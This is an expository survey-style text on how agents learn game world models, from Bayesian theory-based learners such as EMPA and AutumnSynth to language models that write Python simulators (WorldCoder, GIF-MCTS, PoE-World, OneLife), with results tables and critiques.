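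Evans and colleagues' language can invent unseen objects, which EMPA could not do. But it is so rich that some theory will fit any observations. They prove this by constructing a theory that gives each moment its own invented label and lists what was true under each one. For a sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, this theory needs 13 rules and does not predict the eighth step. Two rules, that on causes off and that off causes on, explain the same sequence. The engine therefore looks for the theory with the fewest parts.

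It also requires every theory to be unified in four ways. Chains of relations must connect all its objects, and constraints must connect all its concepts (a sensor can't be both on and off, for instance). Whatever is true at one moment must satisfy those constraints, and causal rules must link each moment to the next. These requirements apply to any subject, unlike VGDL's missiles and doors. When Evans and colleagues removed any one of them, the engine's accuracy fell noticeably. The engine beat the neural networks of the time on cellular automata, simple tunes and puzzles with hidden objects. It also matched people on letter and number sequences, though it was told the order of the alphabet.

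The engine handles its unlimited language by searching a series of limited ones. It starts with a template that allows only a few objects, concepts and rules, and uses a general-purpose logic solver to find the smallest theory that fits. Then it tries larger templates until its time runs out. It can't stop at the first success, because a template that allows more concepts sometimes contains a shorter theory. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that the engine can write significantly larger programs than leading systems for learning logic programs, and proposes newer search techniques for harder problems. The engine only observes, and Evans and colleagues left actions for later work.

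Das and Tenenbaum, with two colleagues, designed another language, Autumn, for small interactive worlds. *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (2023) describes AutumnSynth, which writes Autumn programs from recordings of play. An Autumn rule pairs an event with a change, and the event needn't be a collision. In one world, a white block drifts across the grid, and clicking a button at the edge changes the block's direction. EMPA can't represent this kind of action at a distance.

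AutumnSynth first works out which objects are in each frame and how each one changed. It then searches for a visible event that always accompanies each change. If it finds none, it assumes something invisible is involved and builds a small state machine to track it. In a game based on Mario, clicking fires a bullet only if the player has collected a coin, but the screen never shows the number of coins. AutumnSynth inferred a hidden quantity that explains why some clicks do nothing.

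It found programs that reproduced the recordings for 27 of the 30 worlds its designers made and for the first levels of 21 of EMPA's 27 base games. The six EMPA games it failed on include Push Boulders, whose rules are easy to express in EMPA's language. A learner with a more expressive language can therefore miss rules that are easy to express in a narrower one.

A program can also reproduce a recording without having learned all the rules. In a world with magnets, the synthesised program matched new recordings for only 24% of their length on average before its first error, because the original recording had left out a type of diagonal movement. A second recording raised this to 100%. Das and colleagues made the recordings by hand, aiming to show all the rules, whereas EMPA gathers this evidence itself by exploring.

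The running times show what the search costs. AutumnSynth's fastest version needed between two minutes and almost 14 hours for the worlds it solved in its own collection, and almost 39 hours for the EMPA game Lemmings. Das and colleagues give these figures for Sokoban:

| System | Recording | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 17 frames of 20 × 20 pixels | 48 hours |
| AutumnSynth with the components chosen for EMPA's games | about 200 frames of 130 × 90 pixels | 19 minutes |
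| AutumnSynth with the components chosen for its own worlds | 243 frames of 16 × 16 pixels | more than 8 hours |

The last two rows show the same algorithm on two versions of the game. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger library of components in the second version, which had to cover a more varied set of worlds.

### The engineer's share

To move AutumnSynth from its own worlds to EMPA's games, Das and colleagues changed its library and how it recognises objects, matches them between frames and handles random events. They say that a new domain generally requires such adjustments. One of the assumptions they tuned by hand is that an object doesn't move far from one frame to the next.

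Ahmed and colleagues made a similar admission about theory-based reinforcement learning as a whole in 2025. They wrote that, in practice, researchers design a separate theory space for each set of tasks on which they test the agent, because a single space for everything is so hard to specify. They noted that narrow languages are a popular way to reduce search, but that a learner would need many of them to match the breadth of human competence. Their own agent uses Python instead, but they called writing its abstract actions tedious and added that people disagree about which ones are right.

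EMPA's ability to learn 90 games in minutes is impressive, but its step count leaves out the time its designers spent choosing the 14 effects. That work might be worthwhile for a company that wants an agent for one family of similar tasks, but someone would have to repeat it whenever the agent faced a new kind of task.

### Fixing less in advance

AXIOM, an agent from the company VERSES, starts with much more general assumptions (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that a scene consists of objects, that objects fall into types, that each one moves along simple paths, and that objects affect each other when they are close. It has no list of effects such as "teleport" or "pick up". Instead, it starts from pixels and builds up its own object types, movements and interactions as it plays.

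AXIOM creates a new component when none of its existing ones predicts an event well enough. Every 500 frames it tries merging components, and keeps a merger if its predictions of reward and movement get no worse. Suppose the ball has hit the bottom of the screen in three places, and AXIOM lost a point each time. At first it has a separate component for each of these events. After merging them, it predicts that it will lose a point wherever the ball lands. Without merging, its total reward in one game, Gold, fell from 190 to 45.

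Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple games, for 10,000 steps each, against BBF and DreamerV3, two neural agents that do well on Atari 100K. AXIOM had the highest average reward on six games, by a wide margin in several, and roughly tied for the best on two. It fell behind on Cross, where it scored −68 and DreamerV3 −27, and on Drive, where it scored −49 and BBF −37. The paper claims that AXIOM did at least as well as both agents on every game, which is stronger than these averages support.

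One experiment with AXIOM measures the value of a single piece of human knowledge, the distance at which two objects affect each other. AXIOM normally has to learn this distance. When the researchers set it by hand for each game, the score rose from −68 to −18 on Cross and from −49 to −22 on Drive, better than both neural agents. They acknowledge that the gain requires tuning for each game, and that even AXIOM's general assumptions are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously".

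General assumptions can also fail. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, warn that AXIOM's two main assumptions, separate objects and consistent physics, may not hold in that benchmark's abstract games. Their own program has much weaker assumptions built in. It relies on the same action on the same screen having the same result, and it clicks the most conspicuous shapes first. It records every screen it has seen and goes to the nearest untried action.

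Without learning any rules, this program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games. It had eight hours for each run and up to 96,000 steps in a game. It got stuck on levels with too many possible screens because, like the table of states, it can't apply what it finds on one screen to another.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building in human knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what people knew about the subject, which helped for a while before progress stalled. Search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power, eventually did much better. Sutton's examples of what not to build in include simple ideas about space, objects and multiple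 agents, and much of VGDL consists of such ideas.

AXIOM's results are consistent with this pattern. Its built-in structure helps within 10,000 steps, but the neural agents improved when Heins and colleagues gave them more steps on the games where they had seemed no better than random.

Defenders of built-in structure reply that people have it too. Tsividis and colleagues model how people learn a game, not how intelligence could develop from nothing, so they start with the knowledge that evolution, childhood and culture have given an adult player. The early systems for objects and agents that Kinzler and Spelke describe in infants support this choice. There is also a mathematical argument. A learner that treats every possible set of rules as equally likely can't predict anything about cases it hasn't seen, just like the table of states, so any learner that generalises must have a prior that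 favours some rules over others.

This reply doesn't refute Sutton's argument, which is about where the prior should come from. Evolution produced whatever infants start with through a great deal of trial and error, which is closer to the method Sutton recommends than to an engineer writing a list of 14 effects. Tsividis and colleagues accept much of this. They mention simulated evolution as one way for machines to acquire the same biases, and leave open whether it is better to learn them or build them in.

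Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Sutton's cases concern how well systems eventually perform as computers improve. Tsividis and colleagues count the steps an agent takes in an unfamiliar game. A faster computer does not make those steps more informative, though it can allow more practice on other games beforehand, as in meta-learning.

By replacing VGDL with Python, TheoryCoder moves some way towards Sutton's position while keeping an explicit theory. A language model trained on huge amounts of code now proposes the possible laws, so the designers no longer have to list them. Ahmed and colleagues call this amortised search, because training has already done much of the work that AutumnSynth repeats for every game.

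## How do language models write theories as code?

AutumnSynth needed hours to find a program for some small worlds because it started every search from scratch. An experienced game programmer would write most of the program straight away and then fix the mistakes. Since 2024, several groups have built agents that work more like this. They write theories in Python, which can express any rule a programmer could write down, and use a large language model to propose whole programs. This is the amortised search (or amortised inference) that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

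### What happens to the prior and the posterior

EMPA kept the prior and the evidence separate when it applied Bayes' rule, but a language model combines them. Its prompt contains some recorded play, and its training determines which programs it tends to write in response, so that tendency acts as the prior. This prior is far more informative than EMPA's uniform one, since a model that has read the code of many games may well write that keys open doors before the agent has touched either. But nobody chose it, and it is hard to inspect because many different programs express the same rule.

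Replay verification turns the likelihood into a pass-or-fail test. The agent runs a candidate program on every transition it has recorded and checks that the program reproduces each one exactly. If any prediction is wrong, the language model is given the program and its failures and tries to repair the program.

This loop has no equivalent of the posterior. As the orange block kept moving right, EMPA became more confident that it was a missile but did not rule out a chaser. A language model might write `x += 1` after the first step. That program passes the test equally well after the first step and the third, so the agent has no measure of how strong its evidence is and no record that the block might be a chaser. One could sample hundreds of programs, discard those that fail, and treat the proportions among the survivors as probabilities. This would take a lot of computation, and the proportions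 would still depend on which programs the model tends to write.

Without a posterior, the agent also cannot explore for information gain, as EMPA does. Information gain requires uncertainty about an outcome, and an agent with one deterministic theory has none. The agent cannot list the contacts it has yet to try either, because Python does not limit rules to pairs of colliding objects.

### WorldCoder's loop

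Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, found another way to make the agent explore. Their agent receives a goal in English, such as "pick up the red box", and a symbolic state that gives each object's name, position and properties, such as "locked". They assume that the environment is deterministic.

The agent starts with about ten random actions and records every transition. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, reads a random sample of these records and writes two Python functions: the transition function, $\hat T$, and a second function, $\hat R$, which predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. Because the functions are separate, a new goal requires only a new reward function.

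The two functions must satisfy two conditions. They have to fit the data, so for every recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, with reward $r$ and end-of-episode signal $d$,

$$\hat T(s,a) = s' \quad\text{and}\quad \hat R(s,a,s') = (r,d).$$

The programs also have to be optimistic, meaning that under the program's rules, some sequence of actions must lead from the start of the episode to a positive reward. If the agent's planner can't find one, the program fails, even if it explains everything so far. The language model must then invent a plausible rule that would make the goal reachable.

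Once a program meets both conditions, the agent uses it to plan and follows the plan, except that it takes a random action 5% of the time. When a prediction fails, the program goes back for repair.

### Repairing a door

Tang and colleagues print the programs from one run of a task in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent has to get through a locked door and pick up a box. Its random actions at the start achieve nothing except turning on the spot, so the first program that fits the data covers only turning. The box is then unreachable, and the optimism condition makes the language model guess how walking works. Slightly simplified, it writes:

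```python
def move_forward(agent, objects):
    ahead = square_in_front(agent)
    for thing in things_at(objects, ahead):
        if thing.name == "Wall":
            return
    agent.position = ahead
```

The planner finds a route straight through the locked door. The agent walks up to the door, tries to go forward and stays where it is. The program had predicted that it would be standing in the doorway, so this transition is a counterexample. The language model sees the failure and adds a condition:

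```python
def move_forward(agent, objects):
    ahead = square_in_front(agent)
    for thing in things_at(objects, ahead):
        if thing.name == "Wall":
            return
        if thing.name == "Door" and thing.state == "locked":
            return
    agent.position = ahead
```

The program fits the data again, but the agent still can't reach the box. The language model now guesses that a key unlocks a door of the same colour, and that the agent picks up a key by standing on it. The agent finds that it can't step onto the key, so the next program lets the agent pick up whatever is in front of it. Later the agent tries to pick up the box while still holding the key, fails, and learns to drop the key first. The whole run takes at most 100 actions.

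WorldCoder tests only guesses that would help it reach the goal, whereas EMPA would have touched every object with every other. WorldCoder therefore uses fewer actions but learns little about objects that the goal doesn't involve. Its guesses are good partly because the state includes the names "Key" and "Door" and the fact that the door is locked. The players in the EMPA experiments didn't have this help, since they saw only coloured blocks, and WorldCoder would lose the help of the names if someone renamed the objects.

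### Choosing what to repair, and a guarantee

A repair can fix one error and introduce another, so WorldCoder also keeps earlier programs. It scores each program by the share of tests it passes, and counts reaching the goal only if the program fits all the data. With 40 recorded transitions and two starting states, there are 42 tests, so a program that reproduces 36 transitions scores 36/42, or 0.86. One that reproduces all 40 but finds no route to the goal scores 0.95. A procedure called REx usually repairs a high-scoring program next, but sometimes picks one that has had few repairs. It chooses using probabilities that estimate how likely a repair is to succeed, not how likely a program is to be true.

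Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of actions the agent needs. If the program is right, the plan reaches the goal. If it is wrong in a way that matters, some prediction fails along the route, and the agent gains a counterexample. Let $L$ be the longest of the shortest routes between any two states, and $K$ the largest number of observations of which each one rules out some theory that the others allow. The agent then needs at most

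$$L \times (K + 1)$$

actions. With $L = 30$ and $K = 20$, that is 630. The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly, always finds a program that meets both conditions, and has the true rules in its theory space.

For unrestricted Python, this guarantee is very weak. A Python program can memorise any set of transitions and get just one of them wrong, so $K$ is as large as the number of different transitions in the game. The bound is then no better than the one for an agent that fills in a table of transitions. WorldCoder's speed in practice must come from the language model's preference for sensible programs, which the theorem does not account for.

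### WorldCoder against deep reinforcement learning

In Sokoban, WorldCoder wrote its model of the game from the first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning agents, including DreamerV3, needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder could not solve levels with five or more boxes, a failure Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner. Writing the model used about 400,000 tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) and cost about $15. Planning then needed no further calls to the language model.

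On the MiniGrid task with the locked door, PPO, a standard model-free method, had not succeeded after 300 million actions, while WorldCoder needed at most 100. Both methods received the same symbolic state, so the difference did not come from recognising objects in pixels. It came largely from exploration, since WorldCoder also failed on this task when the researchers removed the optimism condition. On easier MiniGrid tasks, PPO learned to play reasonably well in 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

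The third test was AlfWorld, a simulated household where a robot might have to heat an apple and put it away. WorldCoder typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to earn its first reward, and its programs grew to more than 250 lines. Without optimism, WorldCoder never succeeded. The planner also used a hand-designed score that favours plans whose wording overlaps with the goal.

These comparisons measure the value of GPT-4's prior knowledge as much as the value of writing theories. Sokoban is an old and popular game, and Tang and colleagues agree that GPT-4's familiarity with it almost surely helped. As one check, they tested ReAct, an agent in which the language model reasons in text and then chooses each move itself. It solved only about 15% of basic levels, so knowing about Sokoban isn't enough to play it well. But that knowledge may be enough to write a Sokoban simulator, which is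 all WorldCoder uses GPT-4 for. A better check was to add a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned this rule too.

### Searching a tree of programs

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, independently developed a similar idea and called the programs code world models. Their system receives an English description of the environment and about ten recorded episodes, half of them from random play, and does no exploration of its own. Meta's CWM has the same name but is a language model trained on records of running programs, so it predicts results itself instead of writing a simulator, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*.

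Their method, GIF-MCTS, applies Monte Carlo tree search to the writing of code. This kind of search tries out many branches and spends more effort on those that have done well so far. Each branch here is the beginning of a program, two lines longer than the branch it grew from. The language model has three ways to continue:

- *Generate* keeps the opening lines and writes a new ending.
- *Improve* shows the model a transition that the program got wrong and asks for a new version.
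- *Fix* repairs a program that crashes, with up to three attempts before the search gives up on it.

GIF-MCTS produces more varied programs than WorldCoder because it can begin again from any point, while WorldCoder starts from one complete program and revises it.

The researchers tested both methods on 18 standard environments, some with a few separate actions and others, such as simulated robots, with continuous ones. They also used a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), a grid game whose manual explains which weapon defeats which monster. In the table, accuracy is the average share of next states, rewards and end signals that a program predicts correctly. Returns are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches the same planner using the real environment.

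| Test | Model and number of calls | GIF-MCTS: accuracy, return | WorldCoder: accuracy, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actions | Llama 3, 50 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.60 |
| Separate actions | GPT-4 Turbo, 10 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.79 |
| Continuous actions | Llama 3, 50 | 0.35, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.19 |
| Continuous actions | GPT-4 Turbo, 10 | 0.40, 0.26 | 0.24, 0.20 |
| RTFM | GPT-4 Turbo, 10 | 0.71, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.22 |
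| RTFM | GPT-4 Turbo, 50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64, −0.06 |

GIF-MCTS scores higher in every row, though the first difference for GPT-4 Turbo is within the margin of error, and the WorldCoder tested here is Dainese and colleagues' own version of its first release. Both methods do badly in environments with continuous physics, which takes more than a few readable rules to describe. A neural method trained on the same ten episodes does better in those environments but worse in the ones with discrete actions.

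The accuracy measure can also overrate a program. In a game that gives one reward, at the end of 100 steps, a program that always predicts "no reward, not over" gets almost two thirds of the maximum score without modeling how anything moves. Such a program also gives the planner no reward to plan toward. Dainese and colleagues found that when a fairly accurate program led to poor play, it was often missing end states, because the recordings contain few successful endings.

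Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the tree in GIF-MCTS as a representation of the posterior over world models, and the tree does keep competing programs. But it scores them by how well they fit the recordings, so two programs that fit perfectly and disagree about everything outside the recordings get the same score, and the method returns one of them.

### Board games from their rulebooks

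In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model still more information. It receives a game's full rules in English and records of five games between random players. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was Google's leading model at the time, then writes a simulator that lists the legal moves, updates the board and determines who has won. Each recorded move becomes a test, and the model repairs the code until every test passes or it reaches 500 attempts. To choose each move, the agent simulates 1,000 continuations of the game.

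The ten test games included four newly invented ones, so that the model could not have seen their code. In five of the games, nothing is hidden from the players. For these, the table combines 100 matches as first player and 100 as second against each opponent. One opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and the other ran the same search on the game's real code.

| Game | Average calls to write the simulator | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins, losses, draws against search on the real code |
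|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 200 |
| Connect four | 2.0 | 200 | 3 | 97, 103, 0 |
| Enlarged tic-tac-toe (new) | 2.4 | 182 | 0 | 125, 75, 0 |
| Chess variant (new) | 5.2 | 200 | 189 | 67, 60, 73 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 200 | 200 | 15, 185, 0 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move, and the arena did not list the legal moves. Most of the wins at chess and all the wins at backgammon therefore show that the simulator identifies legal moves correctly, but not that search improved the agent's strategy. The results at connect four and enlarged tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search improved strategy.

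The system struggled with gin rummy, one of the five games with hidden information. After 500 attempts, the simulator still failed about a quarter of the tests. The system beat Gemini, which forfeited nearly every game, but on average lost slightly to a player that moved at random.

Lehrach and colleagues describe their agent and the one using the real game code as similarly good at all five games. But their agent lost 185 of 200 games of backgammon to the other, even though its simulators predicted 99.9% of test moves correctly. Errors that are rare in a test may matter much more in a search that simulates thousands of moves.

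Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, isolated an effect of this kind. He added a tiebreak to a small war game that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the tiebreak can pass every test on random games, and it was at least 98% accurate on the positions that the planner reached. Yet it won only 40% of its games, compared with 50% for a simulator with the full rules. If a rule comes up in a fraction $p$ of random games, the chance that $N$ test games all miss it is

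$$(1-p)^N.$$

A sample of five random games misses this tiebreak 88% of the time, and a sample of 100 misses it 8% of the time. An agent with a posterior over theories could tell that five random games left the tiebreak rule unsettled, but only if the posterior included theories with a tiebreak.

More examples did not solve the problem. When Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written rules but showed GPT-5.4 positions where it applied, the model did not infer it. He concludes that language models translate rules into code and do not infer them from data. That is too strong in general, since WorldCoder learned how keys and boxes work by interacting with them. However, a model can guess those rules from the objects' names, which it cannot do for an arbitrary tiebreak. WorldCoder also has the advantage of testing its theory on its own planned play, where rules that matter for winning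 are more likely to come up.

### Testing repairs on unseen play

Evans and colleagues proved that for any set of observations, a rich enough language contains a theory that fits it, and Python is rich enough. The Apperception Engine looked for the shortest theory, while WorldCoder relies on the language model to avoid programs that merely memorise the observations. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes programs for seven text environments, including mazes, Wordle, an online shop and AlfWorld, using only logs of what an agent did and what text it saw. The programs must track things the text leaves out, such as what is in a closed drawer. The language model learns from one set of logs, and to check that a program does more than memorise them, the system accepts a repair only if it reduces the errors on a second set.

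The system also chooses examples so that the prompt includes both failed and successful uses of each type of action. Logs of a competent agent contain few failures, and without them the model can't learn when an action doesn't work. When Bai and colleagues removed this step from one version of the system, success in live tasks fell from 73% to 60%. Removing the repairs instead reduced success to 65%.

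In the live tasks, a language model suggested actions, a world model predicted the result of each, and the language model chose one. With PatchWorld's programs as the world model, the agent succeeded on 76.4% of tasks, averaged over the seven environments. The agent scored 64.4% with WorldCoder's programs and 75.7% when the language model made the predictions itself. ReAct, which uses no separate world model, scored 74.4%. PatchWorld's lead over ReAct is too small to mean much. The maze scores are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests there were only six test mazes, and solving one more maze would account for the whole two-point lead. On AlfWorld, PatchWorld succeeded on 6% of tasks and ReAct on 17.5%.

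Better predictions did not always lead to better decisions. When Bai and colleagues added a table of memorised responses to their programs, the overlap between predicted and actual text rose from 0.57 to 0.69 (where 1 is a perfect match), but the success rate on tasks fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. With a neural model, the overlap was 0.85 but the success rate was only 63.5%. An agent needs predictions that help it tell good actions from bad ones, and predicting the exact wording often doesn't help with that.

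The clearest advantage of the programs is that they save tokens. When the language model made the predictions, it used about 64,000 tokens per task, while PatchWorld's programs used none. Writing and repairing a program took about 450,000 tokens per environment, roughly what the language model would use to make predictions for seven tasks.

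## How can a theory cope with chance and hidden state?

WorldCoder accepts a program only if it reproduces every recorded transition. This works in Sokoban, where the same push always has the same result. But if a spider wanders the board at random, even the best deterministic program predicts its next square only one time in five, so it has about a $10^{-14}$ chance of reproducing 20 steps. The only programs that pass hard-code the spider's path, and the language model keeps revising rules that were already right.

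Hidden causes lead to the same failure. In a single frame, a player rising through a jump can look exactly like one who is falling, so a program that reads only that frame can't predict the next one correctly in both cases. Crowded scenes are also difficult, because a program that predicts each of ten objects correctly 90% of the time gets the whole scene right only about 35% of the time.

EMPA can represent the spider because its motion types include random walking, but its collision rules are nearly deterministic. Lehrach and colleagues handle chance in board and card games by treating dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra player called "chance". Once the roll is known, their backgammon simulator is deterministic, so exact tests still work. This requires recordings that list every roll, and Atari games don't output their random choices.

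### A product of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each covers one regularity, such as "a player standing on a conveyor belt drifts left". The programs are deterministic Python, but the system treats each one as a probability distribution. If a program sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1, the system puts most of the probability on −1 and a little on every other value. For anything the program doesn't set, all values are equally probable.

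The system then multiplies the distributions together. Let $h_t$ be the history of observations and actions so far, $p_i$ the distribution from program $i$, and $\theta_i$ its weight. The probability of the next observation $o$ is

$$p(o \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o \mid h_t)^{\theta_i},$$

where $\propto$ means that the system rescales the products to sum to 1. Statisticians call this a product of experts.

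Suppose program A gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "stay" 0.2, while program B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With both weights equal to 1, multiplying the two programs' probabilities gives 0.32 for "right" and 0.12 for "stay". Dividing by their sum, 0.44, gives "right" a probability of 0.73, whereas averaging the two programs would give 0.6. A third program unrelated to this movement gives both outcomes 0.5, which scales both products equally and leaves the answer at 0.73. With averaging, each irrelevant program would move the answer towards 0.5. Because multiplication avoids this, the system can keep hundreds of narrow rules at once.

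It starts from a recording of less than a minute of play. For each change in the recording, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o lists several possible causes in English and then writes each one as a program. If the player moves up while touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, in one program the ladder causes the movement, and in another the object does.

The system decides between such programs by choosing the weights that make the recorded frames most probable. If the outcome was $v^*$, the log-probability of that outcome changes with the weight of program $i$ at the rate

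$$\log p_i(v^*) - \sum_v p(v)\,\log p_i(v).$$

A program therefore gains weight if it gave the actual outcome a higher log-probability than it gives, on average, to the outcomes the whole model predicts. If the object in the example moves right, the rate is +0.38 for A and −0.11 for B, so A gains weight and B loses it. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights of useless programs towards zero, and the system deletes any program whose weight falls below 0.01. It repeats this process as the agent plays more.

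Weights can also represent unreliable rules, which EMPA treats as a series of errors. Suppose A is the only program that applies and the object moves right seven times out of ten. If we ignore the penalty, A's weight settles at 0.61, because $0.8^{0.61}$ and $0.2^{0.61}$ are in the ratio 7 to 3. The weights are not a posterior, since the system keeps only the best set and does not measure the uncertainty in that choice.

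The programs can use the whole history, which helps them handle some hidden causes. One program for jumping sets the player's vertical velocity for the next seven steps, so the model can distinguish rising from falling. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this over a shared hidden variable, such as "time spent falling", because every program would have to account for each new variable.

### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

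They tested the system on two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump and avoid a skull for at least 100 actions before reaching a key, which gives the first reward. The recording never included this reward. They also made a Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout and more skulls. They gave the system no recordings of these versions.

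| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's program, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World, at most 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21, so PoE-World lost by about 21 to 9. In Montezuma's Revenge it collected the key, but less reliably than the table suggests. Its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts, and the researchers count repeated attempts with the same model as training.

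PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the player fly around the map. On random frames, PoE-World predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes correctly but only 31% of whole frames. PoE-World also learned hard constraints, such as "a player on a conveyor belt has their feet level with its top", which rule out impossible scenes. The constraints barely changed the accuracy, but without them the planner reached the key in only two of nine attempts.

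Piriyakulkij and colleagues didn't try to solve exploration. Instead, their recordings show the agent how the main mechanics work. The system also relies on an existing tool that reads the objects from the game's memory. They had to repair this tool by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

They also argue that writing one large program is intractable even for Atari. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) challenges this with a single deterministic program for each game. With one of the language models used as planner, its program for Montezuma's Revenge predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead in 49% of decisions, while PoE-World's almost never did. Exact position is a strict test for a model that makes approximate predictions, and the comparison is uneven because Mind-Studio also received a file describing the room's layout and the game's conventions. The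 planner reached five of eight milestones with either program, and also with the real game as its simulator, so the greater accuracy didn't help in play. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't represent random enemies, so an action that looks safe in simulation may still fail.

### Giving credit only to active laws

Crafter is a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a version called Crafter-OO that gives the agent the full state as structured text. Their system, OneLife, learns from one episode, with no goals, rewards or recordings of human play. An agent acting at random would die too soon to see much, so a language model explores instead, told to discover as many mechanics as it can.

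A language model then writes laws, each with a precondition and an effect. It splits complex events into small laws, so a fight with a zombie produces one law for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement. For each attribute of the next state, the system multiplies the predictions of the active laws, which are the laws that predict that attribute and whose preconditions hold.

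Suppose the player steps right while a zombie moves left. The law for walking gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the player's position, and the law for zombies according to how well it predicted the zombie's. The law for crafting a pickaxe is inactive, so its weight doesn't change. A wrong law in a group can lose its weight without affecting the others.

To test the result, Khan and colleagues mixed each true next state with false ones that broke a rule, for example by letting the player make a tool without the materials. They compared OneLife's way of fitting weights with PoE-World's, keeping the exploration and the method of writing laws the same. OneLife's ranked the true states higher than PoE-World's did in 16 of 23 scenarios.

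| Way of setting the weights | How often the true state ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| PoE-World's method | 10.8% |
| No fitting | 13.0% |
| OneLife's method | 18.7% |

OneLife's lead is clear, but it still ranked a false state first more than four times out of five. Oddly, PoE-World's method did worse than no fitting at all. In PoE-World's formula, a program whose condition fails gives every outcome the same probability and drops out of the product, so it shouldn't affect the result either. One possible cause is PoE-World's penalty on large weights, which also shrinks the weights of laws that rarely apply.

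In three tasks, OneLife's model correctly predicted which of two plans would earn more reward. For instance, it predicted that making a sword before fighting two zombies would beat fighting them right away. This is a small test, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### When random outcomes are linked

PoE-World and OneLife predict each attribute separately, given what has already happened. This fails when one random event affects several things. Suppose two guards always turn the same way, left or right with equal probability. A model that predicts each guard separately gets each guard's probabilities right, but it also predicts that they will turn in opposite directions half the time, which never happens.

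*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for planning. The system models an action's certain effects with code and its random effects with a causal graph. In a simulated coffee shop, the graph might link customer satisfaction to the number of customers that day. A language model proposes the links, a search revises them to fit the data, and small neural networks learn the probabilities.

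After 50 simulated days, an agent planning with this model had an average budget of 9,951. An agent that predicted each variable separately had 4,853, although the average prediction errors were about the same. An agent whose model had randomly ordered links ended with 988, so wrong links were worse than none. In a harder theme-park game, 95% of runs with the full model avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% for separate predictions. However, someone has to specify in advance which variables are random.

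### Reasoning about what the agent can't see

An agent searching for a lost object needs an estimate of where the object might be, which it can update as it looks around. The standard framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state.

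In a classic example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. After hearing it on the left once, its belief is 0.85, and after hearing it there twice, it is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97.$$

Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, have a language model write such a model as four short probabilistic programs, which describe how episodes start, how the hidden state changes, what the agent observes and what reward it receives. To update its belief, the agent keeps many guesses about the hidden state, runs each through the programs, and favours those that fit what it observes. The planner rewards actions that reduce the agent's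 uncertainty about the hidden state, so it may, for example, listen before opening a door.

Curtis and colleagues replace exact replay with a measure called coverage, the share of recorded events that have a probability above zero under a program. A random event therefore no longer counts as an error. But coverage can't distinguish a program in which listening is right 85% of the time from one in which it is right 50% of the time, and so useless, because both allow every recorded sound. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards overly broad distributions. They also tried measures that compare whole distributions, but these overfitted more and gave the language model less useful feedback.

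The method matched or beat the alternatives, including a language model that played directly, on two classic problems and five MiniGrid tasks. It also ran on a robot that had to find an apple in a room. From ten demonstrations, the robot learned that the apple was always on a certain kind of furniture, and it searched more efficiently than a robot that considered every place equally likely.

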